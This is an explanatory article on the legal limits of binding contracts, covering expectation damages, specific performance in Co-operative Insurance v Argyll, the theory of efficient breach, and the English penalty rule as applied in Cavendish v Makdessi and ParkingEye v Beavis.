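# Legal limits on binding promises: penalty clauses, duress, efficient breach and other ways out of a contract

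## What a contract binds a person to, and where the law stops

A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that the law will enforce. It lets people who have no particular reason to trust each other make plans that depend on each other's promises. For example, a factory can order a machine for next spring and start pouring the foundation for it now.

No legal system enforces every contract to the letter. Courts in England and the United States usually make a party that breaks a contract pay money instead of doing what it promised. They refuse to enforce some of the sums that parties agree on in advance for a breach, they will not force anyone to work, and they let people out of promises made under threat. Other rules excuse parties when circumstances change radically, or free bankrupt debtors from what they owe. These rules belong to different branches of law, but all of them are escape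 valves, meaning rules or mechanisms that release a party from a promise, or soften it, after it is made. They protect people from promises that turn out badly, but they also make promises somewhat less believable, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to be believed.

### Why anyone would want to be bound

Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money or to do business with anyone it might harm. The right looks like a liability once a lawsuit arrives, but the company needed it to make the deal in the first place.

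Schelling's wider subject was commitment, meaning an act that makes it hard or impossible to change course later, so that others can rely on what one has said. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* traces this idea to his time in graduate school. A negotiator can gain by making it impossible to give way, but this works only if the opponent cannot release the negotiator from the commitment. A promise is different because the person who receives it can always release the person who made it. Contract law keeps this feature by letting the parties change or cancel their contract by agreement.

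When people can't make binding promises, deals fail that both sides would have liked. Schelling's extreme example is a kidnapper who would gladly release his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform. A more ordinary example is a contractor with no assets, in a country that does not imprison debtors. A judgment against the contractor is worth nothing, so a customer may not offer the job, or not on the same terms. People can sometimes make up for the lack of an enforceable contract by staking their reputations or by splitting a large exchange into small steps. Schelling imagined two donors who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, and who deal with their distrust of each other by giving a little at a time. But a machine is hard to deliver in parts, and strangers may have no reputation with each other to lose.

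Economists usually stress that binding contracts protect investment. In the standard account, which Posner (2003) described in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades*, a buyer who can make goods more useful by preparing for them wants a guarantee that the seller will not raise the price once the buyer has spent the money. Demanding better terms after the other side has come to depend on the deal is called a hold-up. In Posner's example, the goods are worth 100 to a factory owner who does nothing to prepare, 120 to one who spends 5 on adjustments, and 128 to one who spends 10. If delivery is certain, the owner does best by spending 10, which leaves 118 before the price. If the chance of delivery is only one in two, the owner does better by spending 5. Then, even if the goods arrive, the owner is left with 115 instead of 118 because the factory is less prepared. Posner used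 the same numbers to show that a buyer can also be too well assured. A buyer who will be fully compensated if the goods don't arrive has reason to spend 10 even when delivery is so uncertain that spending 5 would make more sense.

### Contract, breach and remedy

American lawyers take their definition of a contract from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's unofficial but influential summary of case law. It defines a contract as a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, or whose performance the law treats as a duty. It defines a promise as a display of intention that justifies the other person in understanding it as a commitment. Courts usually judge that intention by outward conduct. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), a course reader, includes the example of a buyer who signs for a flat, honestly believing that the paper only reserves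 it. Judged by outward conduct, that buyer has bought the flat, unless the seller cheated. A contract ordinarily also needs a bargain, with something given or promised on each side, so a promise to make a gift is usually not binding.

A party breaches a contract by failing, without a legal excuse, to do what it requires. Performing late or defectively is also a breach. Open Casebook's *Introduction* describes contract law as the use of state power to make people fulfil their agreements or, more commonly, pay if they do not. Courts usually award expectation damages, which put the victim of a breach in the position they would have been in if the other party had performed the contract. A court can instead order specific performance, which means the party must do what they promised or face punishment for contempt of court. Under the rules in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific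 Performance*, courts have discretion over whether to make this order, and will not make it where damages would be adequate.

Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, grew largely out of judges' decisions. Their courts normally award money for a broken contract and order performance only as an exception. Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, are based on comprehensive codes, which in principle entitle the wronged party to performance.

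### A machine for 100

Suppose that a seller promises a machine for 100, payable on delivery, to a buyer who values it at 150. The seller never delivers. The Restatement's formula, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints, takes the value that the buyer lost, adds any other loss that the breach caused, and subtracts whatever the buyer saved by not having to perform:

150 + 0 − 100 = 50

The buyer did not get a machine worth 150 but kept the price of 100. Performance would have left the buyer 50 better off, so damages of 50 put the buyer in the same position. If the buyer had paid in advance, there would be no saving to subtract, and the damages would be 150.

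Money the buyer spends on preparation does not change the damages. Suppose the buyer had already spent 10 on a foundation that is useless without the machine. Performance would have left the buyer with a gain of 40 (150, less the price of 100, less 10 for the foundation). Damages of 50, less the 10 spent, leave the buyer with the same gain. The Restatement also recognises two other measures, both usually smaller. One puts the buyer back where they stood before the contract, which here means 10 for the foundation. The other returns whatever the buyer has given the seller, which here is nothing.

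Unlike other damages, expectation damages measure the breach against the promise. In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), a surgeon had allegedly guaranteed a patient a perfect hand. New Hampshire's highest court held that damages should equal the difference in value between a perfect hand and the hand the patient had after the operation. The court excluded the pain of the surgery because the patient had agreed to bear it in exchange for the promised hand.

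In practice, the buyer may have trouble collecting the 50. The buyer must prove the loss with reasonable certainty, the seller must have had reason to foresee it, and the buyer cannot recover any loss that buying a substitute would have avoided. If a similar machine is on sale for 120, the damages fall to 20. The buyer then pays 120 for something worth 150 and receives 20, so is still 50 ahead. The full 50 is due only if the buyer cannot find a worthwhile substitute, and that buyer also has the strongest claim to a court order making the seller deliver the machine.

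### Where enforcement stops

The machine contract could run into any of the main limits:

- If the seller fails to deliver, a common-law court will usually award money and leave the machine where it is.
- If the contract fixes a sum for non-delivery, courts enforce an acceptable one as liquidated damages, but refuse or reduce one that they regard as excessive, a penalty clause.
- If an engineer has promised to install the machine in person and walks away, no court will order the engineer to do the work.
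- If the seller gets a higher price by duress, meaning illegitimate pressure that leaves the buyer no reasonable alternative, the buyer can set the agreement aside.
- If someone threatens to smash the machine unless the buyer pays, that is extortion, a crime whether or not the buyer agrees to pay.
- If a war makes delivery impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed, the law may excuse the seller.
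- If the buyer takes delivery and then goes bankrupt, a discharge can end the buyer's personal liability for the 100.

Only some of these limits restrict the parties' power to bind themselves. A default rule applies only when the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so they can replace it with a clause that binds them more tightly. A mandatory rule applies whatever they write. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute, specifies which articles are mandatory in its Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model set of rules that parties to cross-border deals can adopt. The parties may exclude or vary most of the Principles, but not the provisions on fraud, threat, gross disparity and illegality. A court may also reduce a grossly excessive sum agreed for non-performance "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary".

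Parties can, however, agree in advance to give up relief for changed circumstances. The Principles allow relief for hardship only to a party that did not assume the risk, so a seller who agrees to bear the risk of soaring costs cannot later use them as an excuse. National laws generally give parties similar freedom, which businesses use to write force majeure clauses. These clauses excuse or suspend performance when listed events outside a party's control occur, and the parties can make them as narrow as they like.

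The preference for money is partly a default. The parties can replace the court's estimate of damages with their own figure, within the limits of the rule against penalties. They cannot require a common-law court to order specific performance, although a clause asking for it may carry some weight. Such a clause does not help in a contract for personal service, because the Restatement's rule against ordering that service makes no exception for people who agreed to such an order. A person also cannot usefully waive the defence of duress in advance, because whoever could force them to sign the contract could force them to sign the waiver too, and extortion is illegal even if the victim signs.

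A borrower cannot sign away bankruptcy protection in a loan agreement either. Under section 524 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, a discharge takes effect "whether or not discharge of such debt is waived". A debtor may agree to keep owing a particular debt, but must do so before the discharge and after receiving prescribed disclosures, and the agreement must be filed with the court. The debtor can back out until the discharge or for sixty days after the filing, whichever is later. Once a bankruptcy case has begun, a debtor may also give up the whole discharge if the court approves. Bartell (2022) studied such waivers and concluded that they are never voluntary in any real sense. Debtors sign them to settle proceedings that they often have no means to fight, and out of a mostly groundless fear of prosecution.

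Mandatory rules work best when a court can step in before a promise takes effect. This is harder with smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and transfer them automatically when coded conditions are met.

### The reasons usually given

Defenders of these limits mostly appeal to later information, to the protection of the person bound, or to harm to third parties.

The argument from later information is that people promise before they know how things will turn out. By delivery day the seller's workshop may have flooded, or someone else may need the machine far more than the buyer does. Posner observed that the cost of foreseeing such events and writing terms for them leaves all contracts incomplete, so courts have to fill the gaps. But the buyer wanted a promise precisely to be protected from the seller's second thoughts. If calling off the deal would leave both better off, they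 can also agree to do so, and where renegotiation is easy the law's choice of remedy matters less. The argument seems to support default rules more readily than mandatory ones, because parties who foresee that things may change can still choose to be bound. It is more persuasive against promises that run for decades or for life, because nobody can yet judge what they will want.

The more natural defence of a mandatory rule is that it protects people in a weak position. UNIDROIT's article on gross disparity lists several kinds of weakness, including dependence, economic distress, urgent needs and inexperience. Schelling gave a less obvious argument, using the secret ballot as his example. Voters who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their votes, but nobody can effectively coerce them either. An inability to promise can protect people in the same way, but only if they cannot waive it.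 This disadvantages those who would have used the power well, such as a reliable borrower who would trade away the right to a discharge for a lower interest rate. Some scholars think the law goes too far. Krawiec and Oman (2025), in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*, argue that fears of involuntary servitude, concern for autonomy and the need to save courts' time cannot justify a blanket refusal to enforce such contracts.

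Harm to third parties is a different kind of reason not to enforce a contract, because courts can act on it without second-guessing what is good for the people who signed. A ransom agreement may suit both the kidnapper and the family but still encourage more kidnappings. Under the Restatement, courts should refuse specific performance where it would be unfair because it would cause unreasonable hardship to third persons, or where supervising it would burden the court out of proportion to the benefit. Even Schwartz and Scott (2003), who strongly support freedom of contract, make an exception for harm to others. In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, they argue that where a contract between firms harms no one else, the state should apply whatever rules the firms prefer. On this view, firms need little protection from the contracts they sign, though individuals might need more.

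Posner doubted that economic theory could settle such disputes. He judged that, after thirty years of work, its models neither explained the existing rules nor gave a solid basis for reforming them.

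## A supermarket that closed early: damages instead of compelled performance

In 1979 the Co-operative Insurance Society (CIS) let the largest unit in a Sheffield shopping centre for 35 years. The lease required the tenant to keep the shop trading during normal opening hours. The tenant, Argyll Stores, ran a Safeway supermarket there until May 1995, then closed it with 19 years of the lease still to run.

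Argyll admitted that this was a breach but disputed the remedy, and in 1997 the case reached the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* gives Lord Hoffmann's leading speech in full. The shop had lost about £70,000 in the previous year, and Argyll had decided to close 27 of its weaker supermarkets. When CIS heard about the closure, its surveyor asked Argyll to keep trading until it found another tenant to take over the lease, and offered to discuss a lower rent in the meantime. He got no answer, because Argyll had made the man he wrote to redundant in the same reorganisation. Argyll stripped out the fittings within two weeks of closing the shop, and refitting it would have cost more than £1 million.

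The supermarket brought customers to a centre of about 25 shops and took up 30% of the letting space, according to Estates Gazette's *Law Lords to hear Argyll’s appeal against Hillsborough store judgment* (1996). CIS could expect the closure to hurt the smaller shops and weaken its own position at the next rent review, but would have trouble proving by how much. CIS was roughly like a buyer who cannot find another machine, so it asked for specific performance as well as money.

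The trial judge refused because English courts had a settled practice of never ordering anyone to run a business. In December 1995 the Court of Appeal overruled him by two to one and ordered Argyll to trade until 2014, or until someone else took over the premises. Tan (1996), in *Court will order supermarket to keep open*, summarised the judges' reasons. Lord Justice Leggatt thought that damages would probably not cover the landlord's loss, and that the other shopkeepers could recover nothing for theirs. He added that the parties could have written into the lease that a closure would lead only to damages. Lord Justice Roch thought it disrespectful to the law that a company could ignore a clear promise whenever it preferred to pay. Lord Justice Millett dissented. He considered it oppressive to make a company spend an indefinite period running a business it thought unviable, and he thought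 both sides would have expected damages to be the remedy when they signed.

The order never took effect, because the court had suspended it for three months to let Argyll complete a transfer of the lease, which it did. By the time the Lords heard the appeal, the two companies were arguing mostly about legal costs, but the outcome still mattered to the many other landlords and tenants whose leases had similar clauses.

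### Why the Lords refused to make Argyll trade

Judges had usually said that an order to run a business would need constant supervision. Lord Hoffmann explained that this meant the parties could keep coming back to court to argue about whether the tenant was obeying, not that an official would stand in the shop. They would have plenty to argue about, because the lease did not specify how much trade Argyll had to do or on how much of the floor, and a company that had to keep a losing shop open might well spend as little on it as the order allowed.

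Each of those arguments would also be about contempt of court, which is punishable by a fine or prison. Managers would be making ordinary decisions under threat of punishment, which Lord Hoffmann called "no way to run a business". With so much at stake, both sides would spend heavily on every hearing, whereas an award of damages needs only one inquiry. Lord Hoffmann accepted that courts can more easily order a result than an ongoing activity, because a judge can look at the finished work and decide whether it complies. English courts have therefore sometimes ordered specific performance of building contracts and promises to repair.

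Lord Hoffmann also objected to the bargaining position that an order would give the landlord. Running the shop at a loss for years might cost Argyll far more than the closure cost CIS, and CIS could then sell Argyll a release at a price based on Argyll's expected trading losses. He thought this unjust, since the purpose of contract law is to satisfy the expectations of the wronged party, not to punish the other. He also thought it wasteful to make anyone run a losing business when there was another plausible way to compensate the landlord. An order would also prolong a hostile relationship between the two companies that a payment would end.

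These reasons did not rule out compelled performance in every case. Lord Hoffmann could imagine ordering it after a gross breach of personal faith, or where a party used the threat of non-performance as blackmail, but he found nothing like that here. Both parties were large companies with purely financial interests, and both must have known that a court would probably award only damages. This is a fair answer to the charge that Argyll had behaved badly, but a weaker reason to keep awarding damages, since the companies expected them only because courts had always awarded them.

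The difficulty of supervision is a strong reason not to order someone to run a shop, but it has little bearing on an order to hand over a finished machine. The objections about waste and bargaining leverage could apply to either order, and they are the ones economists have examined in most detail.

### A better offer for the machine

In the earlier example, a seller promised a machine for 100 to a buyer who valued it at 150. Suppose the buyer has not yet paid and cannot find a substitute, and a third party now offers the seller 180. If the seller accepts and pays the buyer 50 in damages, the seller keeps 130 instead of 100, the buyer gains the same 50 that the machine would have brought, and the machine goes to someone who values it at 180 or more. This is an efficient breach, one that leaves the parties together better off than performance would, after counting the buyer's loss.

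Expectation damages also discourage the seller from breaching to sell the machine to someone who values it less than the buyer does. If the third party offers only 140, the seller keeps 90 after paying damages, which is less than the seller would get by delivering. The seller gains by selling elsewhere only if the offer is above 150, the machine's value to the buyer.

Damages work the same way when costs rise. Suppose the cost of building the machine jumps to 190 before the seller has built it. The seller would lose 90 by performing, so it pays damages of 50 instead, and nobody spends 190 on a machine worth 150. This is closer to what happened in Sheffield, where Argyll wanted to escape a loss. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, worked through both situations and called them good news and bad news.

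Now suppose the court would order the seller to deliver. A seller with an offer of 180 can still offer to pay the buyer for a release. The buyer would gain 50 from the machine, so will not accept less than that. The seller would make an extra 80 by selling to the third party, so will not pay more than that. Any price in between leaves both better off. The buyer could also take delivery and sell the machine to the third party.

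| What happens | Seller keeps | Buyer gains | Who gets the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers and nobody resells | 100 | 50 | Buyer |
| Seller breaches and pays damages | 130 | 50 | Third party |
| Buyer sells the seller a release for 65 | 115 | 65 | Third party |
| Buyer takes delivery and resells | 100 | 80 | Third party |

In each of the last three cases, the third party gets the machine, and the seller and buyer together have 180 instead of 150. The remedy only changes how they share the extra 30. This is an application of the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. It holds that if people can trade legal rights easily, the rights end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first.

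The example illustrates Lord Hoffmann's worry, though it does not show that damages are more efficient than specific performance. If the cost of building the machine has risen to 190, a buyer with a right to delivery could charge almost 90 for a release, although losing the machine costs the buyer only 50. Lord Hoffmann regarded the difference as an unjust windfall. Someone who thinks the buyer was entitled to the machine, and not just to its value, could regard it as a fair price for giving up that right.

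### What bargaining costs change

The Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is easy, but a release may be hard to negotiate. The seller can get it only from the buyer, and each has reason to bluff about how much they would pay or accept. If the talks drag on until the third party buys something else, the extra 30 is lost. Under a rule of damages, the seller can sell to the third party without first negotiating a release.

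But to award damages, a court has to work out what the buyer lost, which it doesn't have to do if it orders delivery. Suppose the buyer can prove only 20 of the 50. The seller can then profit by selling to someone who offers just 125, since that leaves 105 after damages. The machine would move from a person who values it at 150 to one who may value it at only 125. Eric Posner pointed out that the buyer could prevent this by paying the seller a little extra to deliver, but then the two of them are bargaining again.

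Klass noted further problems with the simple theory. A seller rarely knows what a breach will cost the buyer, so may not know whether the breach is efficient. Lawsuits cost both sides money, and some buyers will not think it worth suing. A seller who expects not to be sued may breach even when the machine is worth more to the buyer than to anyone else.

Ian Macneil, a law professor known for his work on long-term business relationships, criticised the theory of efficient breach in 1982. He argued that every remedy leads to the same result if bargaining costs nothing, and that if it costs something, nobody can say which remedy is best without comparing the cost of negotiating a release with the cost of a dispute after a breach.

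Economists who have made this comparison in theory disagree. Thomas Ulen argued in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance* (1984) that specific performance is more likely than any form of damages to be efficient when the contract does not fix a valid remedy. Shavell, in *Specific Performance Versus Damages for Breach of Contract* (2006), distinguished contracts to produce goods from contracts to transfer existing property. Parties to a contract for goods not yet produced would tend to prefer damages, because an order to perform causes problems if production costs turn out to be high. Parties to a contract to transfer existing property would often prefer specific performance. By this distinction, the parties to the machine contract would probably want damages if the seller still had to build the machine, and might want an order for delivery if it was already in a warehouse.

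### From Holmes to Shavell

The idea that a contract leaves a person free to pay instead of performing is older than the economic theory of efficient breach. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". He was advising law students to look at the law like a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes knew that courts sometimes order performance and imprison people who disobey, but he did not want to base a general theory on the exception.

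Economists later turned this description into a recommendation. Klass traced the theory of efficient breach to a 1970 article by Robert Birmingham, and its influence to *Economic Analysis of Law*, a 1972 textbook by Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father. Some early supporters wrote that the law should encourage efficient breaches. Richard Posner's *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* developed Holmes's view that a contract is an option to perform or pay, so breach is not wrongful.

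Richard Posner did not extend this tolerance to every breach. In later editions of his textbook, he wrote that courts might as well "throw the book at" someone who breaks a promise merely to exploit the other party's vulnerability. One example is a buyer who takes delivery of the machine and then refuses to pay. That breach does not move the machine to a better use, and it makes other sellers less willing to sell on credit.

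Steven Shavell gave the theory a firmer basis in 1980 by comparing real contracts with an imaginary complete one, which would specify what to do in every situation. A complete contract for the machine might excuse the seller from delivering if someone else valued the machine at more than 150. People lack the time and foresight to write such contracts, but damages can lead a seller to act much as a complete contract would have required. Shavell later used the same point to argue that breach may not be immoral when the contract did not address what happened.

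Klass wrote in 2014 that no serious economist still defended the simple version of the theory. The main reason, given in the table, was that other remedies can lead to the same efficient result.

### What was the buyer promised?

Alan Schwartz, a law professor, argued in 1979 that the victim of a breach should be free to choose between damages and specific performance. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* credits him with the first sustained economic argument for this rule. He thought that damages often undercompensate, partly because courts award nothing for the frustration and anger a breach causes (the passage is reprinted in OpenCasebook). He did not expect buyers to insist on performance when damages would cover their losses, because a seller forced to do complex work may do it badly and is expensive to supervise. If he is right, damages would probably undercompensate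 a buyer who asks for performance. Lord Hoffmann's reasoning suggests that the buyer may instead want a court order so that it can charge the seller for release from it.

Friedmann (1989), in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*, objected that the buyer has a right to the machine itself, so a seller who sells it elsewhere profits from something that was no longer the seller's to sell. Critics often compare efficient breach to theft. A thief who values a car more than its owner does, and leaves the full price on the driveway, is still a thief. But the comparison persuades only people who already believe that a contract entitles the buyer to the machine and not just its value, which defenders of damages do not accept.

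Some courts have become more willing to take the profit from a party that breaches. This remedy is called disgorgement, and in the machine example it would give the buyer the seller's whole gain of 80. *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (Markovits and Schwartz, 2011) cites decisions in the United States, England and Israel, although courts have traditionally kept the remedy for narrow classes of cases. In one such case, the US Supreme Court let the CIA take a former agent's profits from a book he had published without the review his contract required.

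The philosopher and lawyer Seana Shiffrin had a more limited complaint in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?* (2012). She objected less to damages than to one reason people give for them, that they make profitable breaches easier. A promise gives someone else the right to decide whether the promisor may do otherwise, and a better offer does not cancel that right. She thought that a state that defends its rules by saying they make profitable breaches easier relies on a reason that people who take promises seriously could not accept, and that trust would suffer if everyone reasoned like that.

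Alan Schwartz, who had argued for specific performance in 1979, replied with Daniel Markovits that a commercial contract typically obliges the seller either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what the buyer would have gained from them. On this reading, a seller who pays has performed the contract, and only one who does neither is in breach. Markovits and Schwartz therefore called efficient breach a myth, arguing that no real breach is efficient.

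Their evidence for this reading is mostly an argument about prices. Suppose an offer of 180 turns up in one deal out of ten. If buyers have a right to delivery, the seller pays 65 for a release each time instead of 50 in damages. That is an extra 15 once in ten deals, or 1.5 per deal on average. Competing sellers will pass this on, so a machine that costs 100 with a right to delivery would cost 98.5 with a right to damages only. The lower price in effect gives buyers their share of the seller's gain in advance. On average they do equally well either way, because 1.5 off every purchase is worth the same as an extra 15 on every tenth. Markovits and Schwartz concluded that both sides would choose damages, because negotiating releases also costs money.

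The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on sellers competing and buyers understanding what they are giving up. Shiffrin's main objection was that it does not show what anyone promised. If a painter agrees to paint a house, the agreement is to paint, and it does not become an agreement to "paint or pay damages" because rational people would prefer that remedy. She pointed out that a customer who sues has to prove only that the painter did not paint, not that the painter also failed to pay. She also thought it strange that a seller could unilaterally make a buyer find a replacement, when the buyer could never force an unwilling seller to make a deal, however profitable.

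The judges in the Sheffield case had disagreed on much the same point. Lord Justice Leggatt read the lease as a promise to trade, because nobody had written in an option to pay. Lord Hoffmann came closer to Markovits and Schwartz when he said both companies must have known that the likely remedy was damages. Their reading is plausible for a lease between two well-advised companies, which could allow for a settled practice when they agreed the rent. It is much less plausible for someone who hires a painter. Markovits and Schwartz confined their argument to commercial dealings, and they acknowledged experiments in which people playing sellers commonly offered more than the buyer had lost.

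### Countries where performance comes first

Civil-law countries such as France and Germany start from a right to performance. In his speech, printed in Estates Gazette, Lord Hoffmann counted Scotland among these countries. He suspected that they differed from England less in practice than in principle, because judges everywhere would consider much the same things before ordering performance, but he said he had not investigated this. Lord Clyde, a Scottish judge, agreed with the result but reserved his opinion on how civil-law systems might approach the question.

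Few figures exist on how often claimants in these countries ask for performance or get it, and the best evidence is about why people with a choice might not ask. Arbel's qualitative study, *Contract Remedies in Action*, found that many claimants prefer damages because orders to perform are hard to enforce, even for unique goods. Their lawyers' interests may differ from theirs, and what they want may change during a dispute. Some claimants who do ask for performance have other reasons, such as showing that they have a strong case, getting a quicker and cheaper result, or improving their position for negotiations after the judgment.

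This gives Lord Hoffmann's suspicion some support, but it also shows that a right to performance can be useful to someone who does not intend to insist on it. Even if courts made few orders for performance, the right could still matter because it could raise the price of a settlement.

### Contracts that ask for performance

Parties in common-law countries can try to get a similar right by writing it into the contract. *Damages Versus Specific Performance* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2015) examined 2,347 contracts of American public companies and found that most did not mention specific performance, although the rate varied substantially by type of contract.

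Companies that leave out a specific performance clause may be content with damages, as Markovits and Schwartz would predict, or they may doubt that the clause would work. Markovits and Schwartz reported that courts in most American jurisdictions do not enforce agreements for specific performance, and thought they should. *Specific Performance*, an article on freedom and commitment in contract law, likewise finds that parties struggle to secure the remedy even when they want it. The variation between types of contract suggests that at least some companies think the clause is worth having.

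Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows why. In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion, in a contract that provided for specific performance. He tried to withdraw in July. Twitter sued to make him complete the deal in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which had ordered reluctant buyers to complete company purchases before. In October, before the trial began, he completed the purchase at the original price.

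The court therefore never had to decide whether to make the order. But most of Lord Hoffmann's objections would have carried little weight. Completing a purchase is a single result that a judge can check, so the court would not have had to supervise how Musk ran Twitter afterwards. The objection about leverage would still have applied, since a buyer who no longer wants a company might pay a great deal for a release. Twitter's shareholders received the contract price rather than a payment of that kind.

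## A parking charge and a company sale: when an agreed sum for breach is a penalty

Parties who want more than a court's estimate of damages can agree in their contract on the sum owed for a breach. If the sum is high enough, it works much like an order to perform, because nobody would choose to pay it. English judges have refused to enforce some of these sums for centuries, and seven UK Supreme Court judges reconsidered the reasons in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). They heard two appeals together, one concerning £85 and the other more than $40 million.

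On 15 April 2013 Barry Beavis left his car at a retail park in Chelmsford for two hours and 56 minutes. Parking was free for two hours, and about 20 large signs warned drivers of an £85 charge for staying longer. ParkingEye, which ran the car park for the landowner, demanded the £85 from Beavis, or £50 if he paid within 14 days. He ignored the demand and ParkingEye sued. The company conceded that the £85 was not an estimate of its loss. It lost nothing when he overstayed, and it stood to gain because all its income came from drivers who broke the rules.

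Talal El Makdessi founded the largest advertising and marketing group in the Middle East. In 2008 he and a fellow shareholder sold 47.4% of it to Cavendish, part of the advertising company WPP, and after the sale Cavendish held 60%. Much of the price was for goodwill, the value of the group's reputation and client relationships, so both sellers promised not to compete with the group. Cavendish agreed to pay $65.5 million in any case and more depending on later profits, up to a total of $147.5 million. But a seller who broke the promise would lose his share of the later instalments, and Cavendish could make him sell it his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill.

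Makdessi later admitted that he had continued to help a competitor without pay. If the clauses were enforceable, he would receive up to $44.2 million less for the shares he had already sold, and would have to sell his remaining stake of about 21.5% at a low price. The group's holding company accepted $500,000 for the harm to itself, and Cavendish conceded that it could not recover any separate loss.

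### From penal bonds to tyres

The rule that Beavis and Makdessi relied on grew out of the penal bond. To secure a £50 loan, for example, a borrower might seal a bond for £100 that would lapse if he repaid the loan on time. If he was late he owed the £100, and the lender did not have to prove any loss. Courts enforced bonds strictly. According to Swain (2022), in *Penalty Clauses*, even repaying the loan was no defence if nobody had formally cancelled the bond.

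The Court of Chancery, which could soften harsh results under the common law, gave borrowers relief in exceptional cases in the sixteenth century and routinely in the seventeenth. It treated the bond as mere security for the real debt and stopped lenders from collecting more than their actual loss with interest and costs. Statutes of 1696 and 1705 made similar relief available in the common-law courts, and by the end of the eighteenth century judges there treated the new procedure as compulsory.

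The courts then developed a rule for ordinary contracts. In *Astley v Weldon* (1801), a contract required either side to pay £200 for any breach. As Swain explains, £200 could not reflect the loss, because the sum was the same whether the breach was serious or trivial.

Chancery had justified the rule by reasoning that the parties never really meant the borrower to pay the larger sum. Nineteenth-century judges accepted that the parties meant what they wrote, but held that enforcing it would be against public policy. They had trouble explaining what that policy was. In the leading judgment in 2015, Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption described the rule as an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice which has not weathered well" and doubted that modern courts would have invented it. They kept it partly because almost every Western legal system has a similar rule, and partly because it protects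 small businesses and professionals whom consumer law does not cover.

For most of the twentieth century, lawyers took the rule from *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915). Dunlop supplied tyres to a garage that promised not to resell them below the list price, and to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube it sold in breach of the contract. The House of Lords enforced the £5. Lord Dunedin contrasted a penalty with a genuine pre-estimate of loss, and suggested four guidelines:

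- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could follow from the breach.
- A sum is a penalty if the breach consists only of failing to pay money and the sum is larger than the amount due.
- A single sum for several kinds of breach, some serious and some trivial, is presumably a penalty.
- A sum is not a penalty merely because nobody could estimate the loss precisely in advance.

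The £5 appears to fail all of these except the last. Dunlop lost nothing directly when a garage sold one tube for a shilling too little. Lord Atkinson, another of the judges, reasoned that Dunlop should win anyway because it was protecting its whole system of distribution, which undercutting could have disrupted. A century later, his reasoning became the basis of a new test.

### Why Makdessi and Beavis lost

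Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption thought that later judges had applied Lord Dunedin's 1915 guidelines too rigidly. A sum that is not an estimate of loss is not necessarily a punishment, even if it is meant to deter breach, since many contract terms are meant to influence behaviour. Under the new test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in having the contract performed. Punishing the party in breach is not a legitimate interest. In a simple damages clause, the only interest will usually be compensation, so the 1915 guidelines will often give the same answer.

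ParkingEye had an interest in keeping spaces free for the shops' customers and in covering the cost of the scheme, plus a profit for itself. The judges compared the £85 with other parking charges. Councils outside London could charge up to £70, and ParkingEye's trade association expected its members to justify anything over £100. Drivers could also avoid the charge by leaving on time.

Cavendish had an interest in the sellers' loyalty. A business whose founder might be helping a rival was worth less to Cavendish, even if Cavendish could not trace a particular loss to anything he had done. The judges saw no legal standard for working out how much less. They preferred to trust the figures the parties had negotiated over six months, with expert lawyers on both sides.

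Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption also thought Makdessi's clauses fell outside the penalty rule. The rule covers only what happens after a breach, because English courts do not review whether the underlying bargain is fair. The two judges read the clause on instalments as part of the price, because the sellers earned the full amount by handing over shares and staying loyal. They took a similar view of the forced sale. Three of the other judges instead applied the penalty test to the forced sale and found that it passed. One of them, Lord Hodge, called the terms harsh but not exorbitant.

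This limit on the rule gives lawyers an obvious way around it. If a contract requires a seller to deliver a machine and to pay 90 for failing to, the 90 can be a penalty. If the contract instead lets the seller choose between delivering and paying 90, paying is not a breach and the rule does not apply. English courts say they will look at the substance of such a clause and not its label, but the Supreme Court accepted that the outcome can still depend on how the clause is drafted. In 2012, in a case about bank charges, the High Court of Australia had tried to close the gap by extending the rule to some payments that do not depend on a breach. The English judges declined to follow it because they feared that courts would end up reviewing many ordinary commercial terms, such as fees for repaying a loan early.

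All seven judges ruled against Makdessi, and six ruled against Beavis. Lord Toulson dissented in the parking case, mainly because of the consumer regulations then in force. He thought they required ParkingEye to show that a driver with a competent lawyer would have agreed to the £85 charge in individual negotiations, and the company had called no evidence of this. For comparison, the basic state pension was then £115 a week. A driver who left a minute late because the exit was blocked owed as much as one who stayed all day, and a few people who overstayed paid for a scheme that everyone used. The majority pointed to ParkingEye's appeals procedure and to the trade association's code, which called for a grace period. Lord Toulson answered that the code was not part of the contract, and that a driver's lawyer would have asked to include it.

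Lord Toulson's point about evidence is strong. The comparison with other charges shows that £85 was normal, but a normal charge can still be too high if drivers have little chance to bargain over it. He also thought the comparison with councils superficial, because they raise much of their parking income from hourly fees that everyone pays. ParkingEye's income depended entirely on breaches, so it had a financial interest in drivers overstaying, although the £85 was supposed to prevent that. The majority treated the profit as part of a legitimate scheme, which is easier to accept when the signs are as clear as they were in Chelmsford.

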